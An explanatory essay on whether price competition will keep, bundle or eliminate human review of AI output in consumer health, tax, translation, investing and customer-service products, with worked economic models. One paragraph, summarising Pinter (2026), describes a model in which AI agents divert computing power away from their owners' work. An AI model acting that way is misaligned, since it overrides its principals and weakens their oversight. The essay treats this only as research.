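# Will price competition strip human oversight out of consumer AI services?

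## What is human review in a consumer AI service, and how is it sold?

Human review means that a qualified person checks an AI's output for the customer before the customer relies on it. Several consumer services now sell this check as an extra on top of a free or cheap AI answer. Counsel Health, an American company, offers free medical advice from an AI with access to the customer's medical records, and charges $29 to add a doctor to the conversation. The customer can bring in the doctor with one click, usually in under 15 minutes between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., and the fee covers seven days. A yearly plan with unlimited visits is $199, which is less than the price of seven separate visits. Price competition could keep human review as a paid extra, push it back into the standard price, or eliminate it.

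Counsel's fee is close to what its competitors charge. Fierce Healthcare's *Counsel Health expands primary AI care model to include lifestyle, chronic conditions* (2026) gives the same $29 and adds that the chatbot became free only in October 2025. In June 2026 Doctronic's *Quality Care in Seconds, Pricing That Makes Sense* offered a free "AI doctor" and a visit with a human doctor for $39, or for the usual copayment for insured patients. Amazon's Health AI, an assistant that explains test results and answers questions about symptoms, is free. A message visit with a clinician from One Medical, Amazon's primary-care chain, costs $29, though Prime subscribers get up to five free as an introductory offer. One Medical's *Get care for a flat fee* lists video visits at $49. In October 2026 Amazon's *Your health, made easy* still listed both prices, as starting prices for children's care that vary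 by condition.

The price of a visit with a human clinician has risen at Doctronic and fallen at Amazon. Doctronic charged $29 around its launch in December 2024, according to Product Hunt's *Doctronic AI Doctors + Human Doctors* (2024), and has since raised the price by a third while keeping its AI free. Amazon cut message visits from about $35 to $29 and video visits from $75 to $49 when it folded its telehealth marketplace into One Medical, Healthcare Dive reported.

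Translation services sell human review in much the same way, but the price can be harder to find. In November 2026, Lara Translate's *World's Best Professional-Grade AI Translation* listed a free plan and a $9.99 monthly plan that covered 330 pages, with extra pages at under five cents each. Lara Translate's *Request a human review on top of AI translations* explains that customers who want a professional translator to review the result have to send in a word count and wait for a quote. MotaWord, which translates websites, publishes its price. Its subscription includes machine translation, and its *Post-Editing Solutions for Clear and Consistent Content* lists human correction from $0.06 a word, before a 10% discount for subscribers. At $0.06 a word, correcting a 250-word page costs $15, about 300 times what Lara charges for an extra page of machine translation.

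The medical fees pay for more than a review of the AI's work. Doctronic sells its visits for prescriptions, lab orders and referrals, and Counsel's doctors also prescribe and refill. Somebody who pays $39 because she needs an antibiotic may not care whether anyone checks the AI's reasoning. Sales of these visits therefore overstate the demand for review itself, possibly by a lot. Lara's linguist is a clearer example of review sold for its own sake. According to Lara Translate's *AI + Human Translation*, the linguist checks the AI's text for inconsistent terms, ambiguous phrases and mistakes in details where they could be serious, such as deadlines, numbers and obligations. The company recommends the AI alone for internal notes and the linguist for contracts.

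### Review, monitoring and approval

"Human oversight" also covers two arrangements that have little to do with paying $29 for a doctor. One is provider monitoring, in which the company's staff read conversations to find misuse, danger or faults, whether or not the customer asked. At Doctronic, for example, licensed physicians review random samples of chats, and the system passes high-risk cases such as chest pain to a doctor or recommends an emergency room, according to Sacra, a site that researches companies for investors. At Amazon, AI "auditor agents" review Health AI's conversations in real time and can escalate them to human clinicians.

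User approval means that the customer confirms an AI's action before it takes effect. It matters when the AI takes actions as well as answering questions. Health AI, for example, can book appointments and help with prescription renewals, and any service of that kind could ask the customer to confirm a booking before it goes through.

These arrangements serve different people. Human review mainly helps the customer who gets it, and where it is an extra, that customer pays for it. Monitoring helps the company, which learns of faults before they lead to lawsuits, and later customers, who get a better product. The customer whose chat the physician reads may gain nothing, since the reading can come days after she acted on the advice. The company pays for monitoring out of general revenue, so customers all contribute a little without choosing to. User approval protects the customer from an action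 she did not want, and it takes her attention but no money. The company pays no one to give that approval, so removing the step would save it almost nothing in a price war, though it might do so to make the product smoother. Because the customer is usually not an expert, she is more likely to catch a wrong date than a wrong dose.

Evidence about one of these arrangements is therefore weak evidence about the others. Companies might keep monitoring their chatbots through a price war but stop offering a doctor, because monitoring a sample costs a fraction of reviewing every case. Similarly, we can't judge how carefully a paid linguist reads by whether customers read before clicking "yes".

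A service can also move from one form of review to another while keeping the same doctors. Nolla Health sells an AI that prescribes acne treatment for $4.99 a month in Utah, which has also let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. The Chinese technology writer 王 (2026) describes the stages the state approved for Nolla in *4.99美元的AI医生* ("The $4.99 AI doctor"). For the first 100 patients, two licensed doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Then, up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and doctors review the prescriptions weekly. By 750 patients, the doctors check a 10% sample monthly. To move up a stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state.

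Human review ends at the 500-patient stage. Doctors still read every prescription, but the patient may already be using the cream by then. The doctors' monitoring can show Nolla and the state whether the AI is getting worse, but it can no longer stop a bad prescription. Giving up review may well be sensible, because the AI chooses only among eight drugs applied to the skin, and the service hands severe cases and pregnant patients to a human doctor. Seeing a dermatologist in the United States also costs $150 to $300, after an average wait of 36 days.

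### Why the check gets split off

A base service is the AI product without human review, such as Counsel's free AI. An add-on is an optional extra on top of the base service, such as Counsel's doctor at $29. A human tier is any plan or one-off purchase that adds a person's review, advice or work, which includes both the $29 doctor and Counsel's $199 membership. Unbundling means putting a separate price on something that used to come with the rest. An ordinary doctor's appointment combines information, judgment and the power to prescribe in a single fee, while these services offer the information separately for free.

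They can do so because an answer costs them very little. AI developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. OpenAI prices GPT-6 Sol, the model behind GPT-6 in ChatGPT, at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. A medical conversation with 20,000 tokens of input, including records, and 3,000 of output would cost seven cents. On OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents and 50 cents per million, the same conversation would cost about a third of a cent. These prices also fall quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI cut the price of the previous version of Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents and $1.20, at a time when customers seemed to care more and more about price.

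American family doctors earned a median of $117.39 an hour in May 2025, according to Wagedex's *Family Medicine Physician Salary*, which draws on official wage data. At four patients an hour, that is $29.35 a patient, 35 cents more than Counsel charges and about four hundred times the cost of the seven-cent conversation. Insurance, software and idle time add to that. Token prices are falling, but doctors' pay has risen slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put mean pay at $240,790 a year in May 2023. For May 2025, Wagedex gives a mean of $255,820 and Becker's Physician Leadership gives $244,180, apparently because one of them has confused the mean with the median.

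The company can, however, buy less of the doctor's time per case. Doctronic's 50 physicians see 15 or more patients an hour with the AI's help, against four in traditional practice, according to TBPN Digest's *Doctronic raises $40M Series B for AI-native care platform* (2026), a summary of an interview with Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz. Doctronic claims a tenfold gain in efficiency, but these numbers show a gain of a little under fourfold. At that speed, the doctor's pay per patient drops below $8. This is still more than a hundred times the cost of the AI's part, and it recurs with each new patient, whereas the large cost of writing the AI's software is paid once and each answer after that adds little.

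A company that put a doctor behind every conversation would have to recover between $8 and $29 per conversation while competing with free services. Many of those conversations would be about what a cholesterol reading means or which allergy pill is safe to take with a prescription drug, and customers might not want to pay anything close to $29 for a doctor's review of the answer. Selling the review separately spares these customers the cost. It also lowers the price that buyers see and compare first, which is $0 at Counsel.

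Customers may end up paying more than the headline price. In *He Thought It Was a $49 Video Health Consult*, Tahir (2026) describes a 64-year-old One Medical member in Texas who booked a video visit believing it would cost $49, but was billed more. He was buying a human visit rather than an AI's answer, but his mistake is relevant to any service with paid extras because companies compete hardest on the price that customers look at.

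Whether someone buys the add-on depends on her willingness to pay, the most she would pay to get something or avoid it. If a doctor's review is worth $20 to her and costs $29, she won't buy it. If the company lowers the price to $15 by giving the doctor less time, she may. But her willingness to pay reflects only what she expects to gain herself, and leaves out external harm, a loss from an AI error that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller. Suppose a shop has an AI translate the safety instructions for a heater. A mistranslation could burn a customer who had no part in the decision to skip a linguist's review. The shop may therefore turn down a review even when its benefit to everyone affected exceeds its price.

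### Included, optional or gone

Price competition can lead to one of three outcomes for human review. Review can stay included in the price, so that every customer pays for it whether or not her own case needs it. Unbabel, a translation product for businesses, works roughly this way. Its software scores its own translations and flags the weaker ones for optional review by human editors, and customers pay by volume with no separate charge for review, according to its listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. A company can afford to include review by checking only some of the output. Review can also survive as a paid option, as at Counsel and Lara. Or it can disappear, so that no customer can pay to have a person check the AI's output first.

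A company under price pressure can keep a human tier on its website while cutting the time doctors spend on each patient. A doctor who sees 15 patients an hour has four minutes for each. Human review can also disappear from one service but remain for sale elsewhere. Users can take an AI's answer to their own doctor, but they then have to pay and wait for a full appointment, and the doctor may start from the beginning.

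A low share of customers buying human review is weak evidence of harm, and no evidence that review has become unavailable. If two customers in a hundred pay for a doctor's review, the other 98 may have judged, perhaps rightly, that their question didn't need one. They can still buy it later if they have a worse symptom. If the service removes the option, the two lose something they were willing to pay for, and the other 98 lose the chance to buy it later.

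Low uptake of a human tier can still be a warning, because the company must pay a doctor on call even when nobody calls. Counsel promises access to physicians 13 hours a day, seven days a week. At the median wage, keeping one doctor on duty for all those hours would cost about $1,526 a day, which would take 53 visits at $29 to cover. With fewer visits, the company must raise the fee, let people wait longer, share its doctors with another line of work or stop offering them. State licensing makes this worse because a doctor can generally treat only patients in states where she holds a licence, so a small service may need several doctors on duty even if one could see every patient. A human tier bought by a small share of users can therefore last for years at a company with millions of users but fail within months at one with ten thousand.

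## What has happened to paid human tiers so far?

The best sales figures for a human tier come from American tax software. Intuit sells TurboTax, software for people who do their own taxes, and TurboTax Live, which adds a tax expert. In the year to July 2026, revenue from Live rose 37% and made up 53% of TurboTax's $5.3 billion total. Over the same year, returns filed through TurboTax online fell 2%, from 35.5 million to 34.9 million.

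Live accounts for about $2.8 billion of TurboTax's revenue, leaving about $2.5 billion for everything else TurboTax sells, down from about $2.9 billion a year earlier. Revenue from TurboTax without an expert therefore fell by roughly 14%, while revenue from the human tier rose by more than a third.

Cheaper competitors caused part of that fall. In Intuit's *Third-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026), chief executive Sasan Goodarzi told investors "We lost on price" among people who do their own taxes and earn less than $50,000 a year. By August, according to the *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026), price had become the main reason customers left TurboTax. The company expected the number of American filers to fall by only 0.3%, so a shrinking market explains little of the fall.

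Most of the decline in Intuit's customer count came from people who had paid nothing. In May Intuit expected about 7 million of these customers, down from 8 million, and 2% growth in paying online customers. Some free customers may have left over price when their taxes became complicated enough to trigger a charge, while others may have stayed and started paying. Intuit doesn't say how many did each.

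More than three-quarters of the customers Live added came from Intuit's own do-it-yourself TurboTax, so each switch lowered the do-it-yourself figure and raised Live's. Live's revenue rose by about $760 million, while revenue from the rest of TurboTax fell by about $410 million. Not all of the 14% fall was therefore business lost to competitors, and the customers who upgraded chose to pay for a human after managing without one.

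Live's customer numbers grew by 38% and its revenue by 37%, so the average customer paid about the same as before, or slightly less. This growth therefore did not come from the expert becoming a luxury product.

This source of growth is weakening. Intuit expects Live's revenue to grow by only a mid-teens percentage in fiscal 2027, because fewer do-it-yourself customers will upgrade, and expects TurboTax as a whole to grow by 2% to 3%. If Live grows by 15%, the rest of TurboTax would have to shrink by about another 12% to match that forecast, and Live would make up almost 60% of TurboTax's revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q1 2027* (2026) reported that in November the company trimmed its outlook for the consumer division, which includes TurboTax. Intuit also cut its forecast for Credit Karma, its personal-finance app, at the same time, so the trim may have little to do with tax experts.

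### What Live's customers are buying

Live's growth is a poor measure of demand for human review, because Live's experts do more than review. With Expert Assist, the customer fills in the return, asks an expert questions along the way and has the expert review the result before filing. With Expert Full Service, the expert prepares the whole return, so the customer may have no AI answer for anyone to check. Intuit's results don't split Live's revenue between the two services.

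The prices make the split harder to guess. The Star-Telegram listed Expert Assist at $59 to $209 for a federal return in 2026, and Full Service from $129. But a TurboTax announcement carried by Webull offered Full Service for a flat $150, including state taxes, to anyone who filed by the end of February. A customer with complicated taxes could have paid less for an expert to do everything than the $209 top price for having an expert check her own work. Some of Live's new customers presumably came for that offer. Intuit put the growth in new Live customers at 29%, excluding one-time offers.

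Intuit now also sells expert review almost on its own. Credit Karma Tax, launched in October 2026, uses AI tools to prepare federal returns of any complexity for free and charges $15 for a state return. *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing* (Bacudo, 2026) gives the launch price of an "expert final review" as $39. A separate $29 bundle includes live product support, audit defence and identity protection, but no expert review.

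| Product | Price in 2026 | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Karma Tax | Federal free, state $15 | Nothing |
| Credit Karma Tax with final review | $39 more | Reviews the return before filing |
| TurboTax Expert Assist | Federal $59 to $209, state $59 to $69 | Answers questions and reviews the return |
| TurboTax Expert Full Service | Federal from $129, state $69 | Prepares the return |

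The $39 review is a much better test than Live. Credit Karma describes it as a strictly optional "peace of mind" service, and customers can file a complete return without it. Intuit also guarantees that it will pay penalties and interest if a calculation error in the free product leads to a fine. That leaves the expert to catch mainly mistakes that correct arithmetic can't prevent, such as a deduction the customer never mentioned or a child claimed by both parents. The first full tax season after the launch begins in early 2027, so sales figures for it aren't available yet.

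Price competition has so far pushed Intuit towards a free base service with a paid human tier. *Intuit hits a record milestone of $20 billion in revenue* (Estrada, 2026) describes how the company accepts lower initial revenue per TurboTax customer to win customers faster, and hopes to earn more from them later. Intuit has good reason to keep selling access to experts, since more than half of TurboTax's revenue now depends on them. It has an equally good reason to spend less expert time on each customer. Intuit promised investors a "trusted human expert who reviews, signs and takes accountability", and said in the same remarks that it plans to use AI to help experts serve more customers.

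Live can grow while human work on tax returns declines. Intuit estimates that Americans spend about $37 billion a year on assisted tax preparation and $5 billion on doing it themselves. Most of the $37 billion goes to accountants and high-street preparers. When one of their clients switches to Live, Intuit gains a customer for its human tier, but that client may get less human attention than before. Do-it-yourself filers who upgrade to Live get more human attention, and they have been the larger group so far. Intuit wants a greater share of Live customers to be new to the company, and the number of these customers grew by 15% in fiscal 2026.

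### Investing: from automated advice to hybrids

Automated investment services, often called robo-advisers, began without human advisers. Betterment and Wealthfront, two American start-ups, opened to the public around 2010 and 2011. Customers answered questions about their age, goals and tolerance for risk, and the software bought a mix of cheap index funds and kept the proportions steady. Both companies competed on price with human advisers, who typically charged about 1% of a client's savings each year.

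Investment firms then brought human advisers back as a paid tier. Vanguard, the fund company, launched a hybrid service in 2015 that combined software with human advisers for 0.30% of assets a year and required at least $50,000. Betterment followed in 2017 with human advice for accounts of $100,000 or more. By 2025 its Premium plan cost 0.65%, compared with 0.25% for software alone. Wealthfront kept its service automated and grew large enough to list on the stock market in December 2025, so an investment service can evidently survive without offering human advice.

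Vanguard's analysis of the market puts the usual fee at about 0.30% a year for automated advice and about 0.85% for a hybrid. The hybrid therefore costs an extra $110 a year on a $20,000 balance, which buys very little of an adviser's time, and an extra $2,750 on a $500,000 balance, which buys a good deal. This is why companies set minimum balances, which often keep small savers from buying the human tier even if they would gladly pay the percentage.

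A flat fee has the opposite problem because it takes a larger share of small accounts. In 2019 the broker Charles Schwab began charging $300 to set up a financial plan and $30 a month for continued access to a human planner, with a $25,000 minimum that still let small savers in. After the first year, a customer with $500,000 paid 0.07% of her savings annually, while a customer with $25,000 paid 1.44%, more than a traditional adviser usually charges.

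The services that closed have mostly been cheap automated ones. JPMorgan Chase shut its automated adviser in 2024, and Goldman Sachs transferred its digital accounts to Betterment the same year. In 2025 Ellevest, an investment company for women, also transferred its automated accounts to Betterment and concentrated on providing human advisers to wealthier clients. Its smaller customers still got cheap automated management, but from Betterment. If price competition were simply driving out the more expensive product, Ellevest would have kept its automated accounts and dropped its human advisers.

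Hybrid advisers also rarely review the software's individual trades. They mostly talk customers through retirement or a house purchase, or persuade them not to sell in a crash. Investors have shown that they will pay for a person alongside software, but it is harder to tell from these fees whether they would pay for someone to check the software.

### Health: no published share

Nobody seems to have published the share of AI health users who pay for a doctor. Counsel, Doctronic and Amazon all advertise what the doctor costs, but readers can't infer from a price of $29 or $39 what share of users pay it.

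Doctronic's 50 physicians could see roughly 30,000 patients a week at most, if each worked 40 hours and saw 15 patients an hour. If a million people a week used the free AI, at most 3% of them could see a doctor. The real number of weekly users could be far from a million, and the physicians may well work part-time, so this calculation illustrates how quickly a free service can outgrow its doctors rather than estimating demand.

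Even a published share would overstate demand for review, since some patients come for a prescription and others don't pay the full fee. It would be most useful to know how often users still paid for a doctor to look at the AI's answer when it had answered their question in full and they needed no prescription.

Price changes are the only public hint of how many people pay for human tiers, and they conflict. Doctronic probably wouldn't have raised its fee if hardly anyone had been paying the old one. Amazon may have cut its prices because too few people were paying, or because it wanted to bring more patients into One Medical's clinics.

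### Customer service: cutting people and bringing some back

Companies usually offer human customer service at no extra charge and decide for themselves whether to keep it. These cases therefore provide little evidence of customers' willingness to pay for a human, but they do show how companies respond when customers notice that they have cut spending on staff.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting again with a small pilot,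 so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna restored the option of a human agent while giving its AI assistant more of the work. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, 153 more than at the start, and had saved it $60 million. These figures don't fit the common claim that Klarna's return to offering human agents proves that replacing them with AI failed.

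Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, reversed its job cuts more completely, though on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to answer them, and took the dispute to the workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and dropped the cuts. Without a union to contest its figures, the bank might have reversed the decision later or not at all.

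Polls make such reversals look more common than these cases show. Orgvue, for example, reported in 2025 that 55% of business leaders who had made staff redundant because of AI thought they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it profits if executives believe that their rivals planned badly. The answers also don't show what the mistakes were. A leader who dismissed a hundred people could answer yes while thinking that only ten of those dismissals were wrong.

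Customers also alerted Klarna and Commonwealth Bank when their bots failed, but a tax or medical service may not get that warning. A customer whose refund hasn't arrived knows that the bot has failed and calls again, while one whose AI-prepared tax return misses a $600 credit is likely to be satisfied. Companies will therefore probably be quicker to bring people back for work where customers can see the failures.

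### Who buys, and who goes without

Human tiers have sold best to people with more money. TurboTax lost ground among do-it-yourself filers earning under $50,000 and gained among the customers who bring in the most revenue. Hybrid investment services require minimum balances that exclude small savers. Richer people tend to have more complicated taxes and larger portfolios, so an error would cost them more and the fee is smaller relative to the money at stake. That could explain the pattern even if they care no more than others about having a person involved.

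But people with low incomes can also have a lot at stake in their tax returns. The earned income tax credit, a federal payment to low-paid workers, can exceed $8,000 for a family with three children, and its rules about which children count are easy to get wrong. That payment matters more to a mother earning $25,000 than a missed deduction does to a surgeon. A $39 review would cost her less than half a percent of the credit. She may not have $39 to spare until her refund arrives, though Credit Karma lets customers pay for the review from the refund. This option should help people who think the review is worth buying but are short of cash in February, though not those who wrongly believe that their return is simple.

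Sales figures don't show why people go without expert review. Some tax filers may not need it because they have a single employer and nothing for an expert to find, or because they have asked a relative who is an accountant. Others may want a review but be unable to afford it, or may never notice the option. Low sales are harmless if most people are in the first group, but a problem if most are in the second. Intuit's results include customer numbers and revenue but not how many mistakes its experts found, so they don't show which group is larger.

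Comparing the error rates of people who bought a review with those of people who didn't wouldn't settle it either. Buyers probably have harder returns, and could have more errors than non-buyers even if the experts did excellent work. A company could avoid this problem by giving a free review to a random sample of customers who had declined to pay for one, then counting how many of their returns the expert changed and by how much money. Intuit could do this on Credit Karma Tax in a single season. If the experts changed one return in two hundred, most of the people who declined were right not to pay the $39.

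## What happens when buyers understand human review?

Suppose everyone who declines a paid review has judged its worth correctly. An AI answer costs a company $1 to supply, and human review adds $10. The service has 1,000 buyers. Review is worth $15 to each of 300 buyers, perhaps because they have a worrying symptom or a large contract, and $4 to each of the other 700. At the start, every company reviews every answer and charges $11, which just covers its costs.

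A rival that sells the AI's answer alone for $1 wins the 700 buyers who value human review at $4. Each of them saves $10 and ends up $6 better off. The 300 who value review at $15 keep paying for it because it costs them only $10. Companies end up selling the AI's answer for $1 and review for $10 more.

This split is better than reviewing everyone. Review gives the 300 buyers $4,500 of value for $3,000, a net gain of $1,500. Reviewing all 1,000 would create $7,300 of value at a cost of $10,000, a loss of $2,700.

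A cheaper AI doesn't change these choices. If the price of an AI answer falls from $1 to 10 cents, review costs a hundred times as much as the answer instead of ten times, but the 300 buyers still pay $10 for something worth $15. A more accurate AI can change their choices, because it leaves the reviewer fewer mistakes to find. If greater accuracy cut the value of review from $15 to $9, they would rightly stop paying $10 for it.

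The 300 may also lose bargaining power when the 700 leave. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models this effect in legal services, where better low-priced challengers take the price-sensitive work and leave the premium firm with clients who react less to price. If only one company offered review, it could charge the 300 close to $15 and keep most of the $1,500. Competition between human tiers would bring the fee back towards $10. In the legal model, the premium firm's own use of AI also puts downward pressure on its price by lowering its costs.

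### The cost of keeping reviewers available

Suppose that, besides paying for each review it sells, the company must spend $2,000 to keep reviewers available while it serves these 1,000 buyers. Spread over the 300 who buy a review, that raises the cost of each review from $10 to $16.67. Nobody will pay more than $15, so the company closes the human tier.

Closing the tier is the right decision here because it costs $5,000 to run and would give the 300 buyers only $4,500 of value. The old practice of reviewing everyone would have spread the $2,000 fixed cost across all 1,000 buyers, at $2 each, but it would have made each of the other 700 pay $12 for something worth $4 to her.

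A review tier can also close even though buyers value it at more than it costs. Suppose review is worth $28 to 100 of the 300 buyers and $14 to the other 200. Together they value it at $5,600, and it costs $5,000. If the company charges everyone $14, it takes in $4,200 and loses $800. If it charges $28, only the 100 buy, and it takes in $2,800 against costs of $3,000. No single price covers the cost, so the company would have to charge the two groups differently or sell a yearly membership like Counsel's, which brings in money whether or not the customer calls a doctor.

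Fixed costs also make closures sudden. If buyers value a review at $15, each can contribute at most $5 towards the $2,000 fixed cost, so the tier needs 400 buyers. If it has exactly 400 and one leaves, the other 399 lose their review too. Two services with 300 such buyers each would both close their tiers if they kept separate reviewers. If they shared one group of reviewers for the same $2,000, each review would cost $13.33 and both tiers could continue. Price competition is therefore likely to leave a few large suppliers of review, some serving several AI companies.

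### When errors hurt other people

Unreviewed answers can also cause external harm, such as burns from mistranslated heater instructions. In this example, that harm averages $8 per unreviewed answer, and review would prevent all of it. The table shows each policy's net gain relative to reviewing nobody.

| Costs and harms included | Review the 300 | Review everyone | What the market does |
|---|---|---|---|
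| $10 per review | $1,500 | −$2,700 | Reviews the 300 |
| $2,000 fixed cost as well | −$500 | −$4,700 | Reviews nobody |
| $8 of external harm as well | $1,900 | $3,300 | Reviews nobody |

Reviewing everyone is now worth $15,300, with $7,300 in value to the buyers and $8,000 in avoided harm, and it costs $12,000. Sellers still drop review because the people who would suffer the burns aren't the customers. The 300 buyers still face a fee of $16.67 for something worth $15 to them, and the other 700 still prefer the answer at $1. This is a market failure, because every buyer and seller acts sensibly on her own costs and benefits, yet the total is $3,300 worse than it could be. Liability rules can make the seller pay for some of that harm.

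How much review is best depends on how much harm it prevents. If it prevents more than $6 of harm per answer, it is best to review everyone's answers. Between $1.67 and $6, it is best to review only the 300's, so closing their tier, as the market does, is a mistake. Below $1.67, it is best to review nobody's, which is also the market outcome. Many consumer questions probably fall at the low end, since a wrong answer about a sore knee mostly hurts the person who asked. Reviewing translated safety instructions could easily prevent more than $6 of harm per answer.

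Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this kind of failure to spread. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating work, but the cost of checking that work can fall only so far because checking takes human time. Companies then profit from using unchecked AI while other people bear the risk. The 1,000-buyer example supports part of this argument. A lower AI price brings in new buyers with questions that weren't worth $1 before, and each unreviewed answer adds external harm, although the lower price doesn't make existing buyers drop review. Catalini and colleagues also argue that automating junior work will leave fewer people to become experts. That would raise the cost of review, and at $15 even the 300 buyers would gain nothing from it.

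But more checking isn't always an improvement. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose AI agents may divert computing power from the work their owners want. This diversion raises the risk of a loss shared by all companies, but owners take that risk as given when they invest, so they ignore their own contribution to it. In the model, extra spending on verification doesn't necessarily make people better off, because when all companies verify more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents regain some of their incentive to divert. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help. The model describes a whole economy, and its verification is closer to provider monitoring than to a doctor's review of one patient's answer, so it is a weak guide to the future of a $29 consultation.

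### Whose opinion of quality counts

Companies also have to decide how good the review should be. Michael Spence showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that a seller with market power may choose the wrong quality even when buyers understand it perfectly. The seller in his model offers one quality at one price. If it improves the product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, who would leave if the increase were any bigger. The improvement's value to other buyers doesn't affect the seller's decision.

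For a given number of buyers N, the seller improves quality until N times the marginal buyer's valuation of a further improvement equals the cost of that improvement. Society would do best if the seller used the average buyer's valuation instead. Quality is too low when marginal buyers care less about it than the average buyer does, and too high when they care more.

In *201 Notes*, Zhang (2012) illustrates this with newspaper advertising. In the example, better-educated readers get more from a newspaper but also dislike its advertisements more. At an ordinary price, the marginal reader is the least educated one, who minds advertisements least, so the publisher prints too many of them. If the publisher in effect paid people to take the paper, the marginal reader would be the most educated one, and the publisher would print too few advertisements.

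Now suppose review costs only $6 and a company sells a single version to all 1,000 buyers. Review is worth $7.30 to the average buyer, so including it would create a net gain of $1,300. But if the 700 are close to leaving, the company can raise its price by only $4 without losing them, so it leaves review out. Selling review separately for $6 would create a net gain of $2,700 from the 300 who buy it, more than including it for everyone.

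A company that charges separately for human review usually gives everyone in that tier the same service, so it still has to decide how thorough the review will be. At the median wage of an American family doctor, another minute of reading costs about $2. Suppose that minute is worth $3 to the average customer but $1 to the one who nearly didn't buy. A company with little competition would leave the minute out, because it could raise the price by only $1 without losing that last customer. A rival could offer a longer review at a higher price, but only if it attracted enough customers to cover the cost of a second group of reviewers.

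Competition can also push quality too high. *Quality overprovision in cable television markets* (Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum, 2018) uses almost 12,000 yearly observations of local systems to study American cable companies from 1997 to 2006. It measures quality by the number of channels, giving more weight to expensive ones. Quality was 23% to 55% above the best level for society, and prices were 33% to 74% too high. With smaller, cheaper packages, the average customer's gain from cable would have more than doubled. The excess quality came from competition with satellite companies, which offered bigger packages, and it essentially disappeared in a simulation without them.

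Much of the competition for consumer AI services comes from free products, which should push the services towards less review. AI health services also compete with ordinary doctors, so some may include more human attention than their customers would pay for.

Spence points out that a regulator's task is harder than the seller's, because prices don't reveal buyers' average valuation. In the 1,000-buyer example, sales at $10 show that 700 people value review at less than $10. They don't show whether those people value it at $4 or $9 on average, a difference of $3,500 in the total value of reviewing everyone.

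### When competition makes products safer

Companies can also reduce errors by improving the AI, and competition may encourage them to do so. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider doesn't bear these losses directly. It first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can then add its own safety training before competing for customers.

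An agency's cost per sale is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the part of the accident cost that training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces it. The agency's own safety data is k, and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data fits the agency's work less closely and so counts for less. The agency adds data until the savings from collecting more, across all its sales, no longer cover the cost of collecting it.

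An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole doesn't gain from this switching, so competing agencies invest more in safety than the amount that would maximize the industry's total profit. In an example with five agencies, their products score 0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1, and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accident cost. If the provider adds little training of its own, the formulas put the agencies' safety level about 53% above the one that maximizes industry profit.

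That isn't necessarily too much safety, since the agencies in this example still end up about 3% below the level that maximizes the sum of profits and customers' gains. That sum also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Adding competitors can reduce safety. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's safety level by about 17%, because each has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of training.

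The provider may invest too little in training because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit to the agencies. If it receives half, it will spend another dollar on training only if that dollar saves the agencies at least two. The agencies could gain by jointly paying for more training, but each negotiates its own fee.

Tsoy's result for the agencies mostly doesn't carry over to human review. An agency pays once for training that helps in every later conversation, whereas review adds to the cost of each sale. A company would pay for a review only if it saved more than its price in accident costs on that sale. A $10 review is worth buying to avoid $12 in refunds and lost reputation, but not to avoid $6, however many rivals the company has. Unlike in the agencies' case, competition doesn't push spending above the level that is best for the industry.

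The $2,000 for keeping reviewers available is an exception. Like the cost of training, it stays the same however many customers there are, so a company might pay it to attract buyers from a rival with no doctors on call. The same applies to spending on software that helps doctors review faster.

The agencies' incentive to add safety training also depends on their paying for accidents. If they pay nothing (b is zero), they add none. A consumer service that leaves its customers to bear the losses is close to this case. Informed buyers would restore some of the incentive by paying less for risky answers, but they wouldn't pay less because of harm to other people.

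Competition can reduce quality even when companies invest in it upfront. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, study digital goods that a seller can copy, or deliberately make worse, at no extra cost. A monopolist invests too little in its best version and gives some buyers a degraded one. Competition drives the price to zero for any quality that a second company can match. More buyers then get the full version, but companies invest even less in its quality. Tsoy's agencies avoid this outcome because their products differ in ways other than quality, which leaves them a profit margin that can cover the investment.

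The model of digital goods fits free AI answers fairly well. The older model in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) fits human review better, because in it each unit of a given quality costs the same to produce, however many the seller makes.

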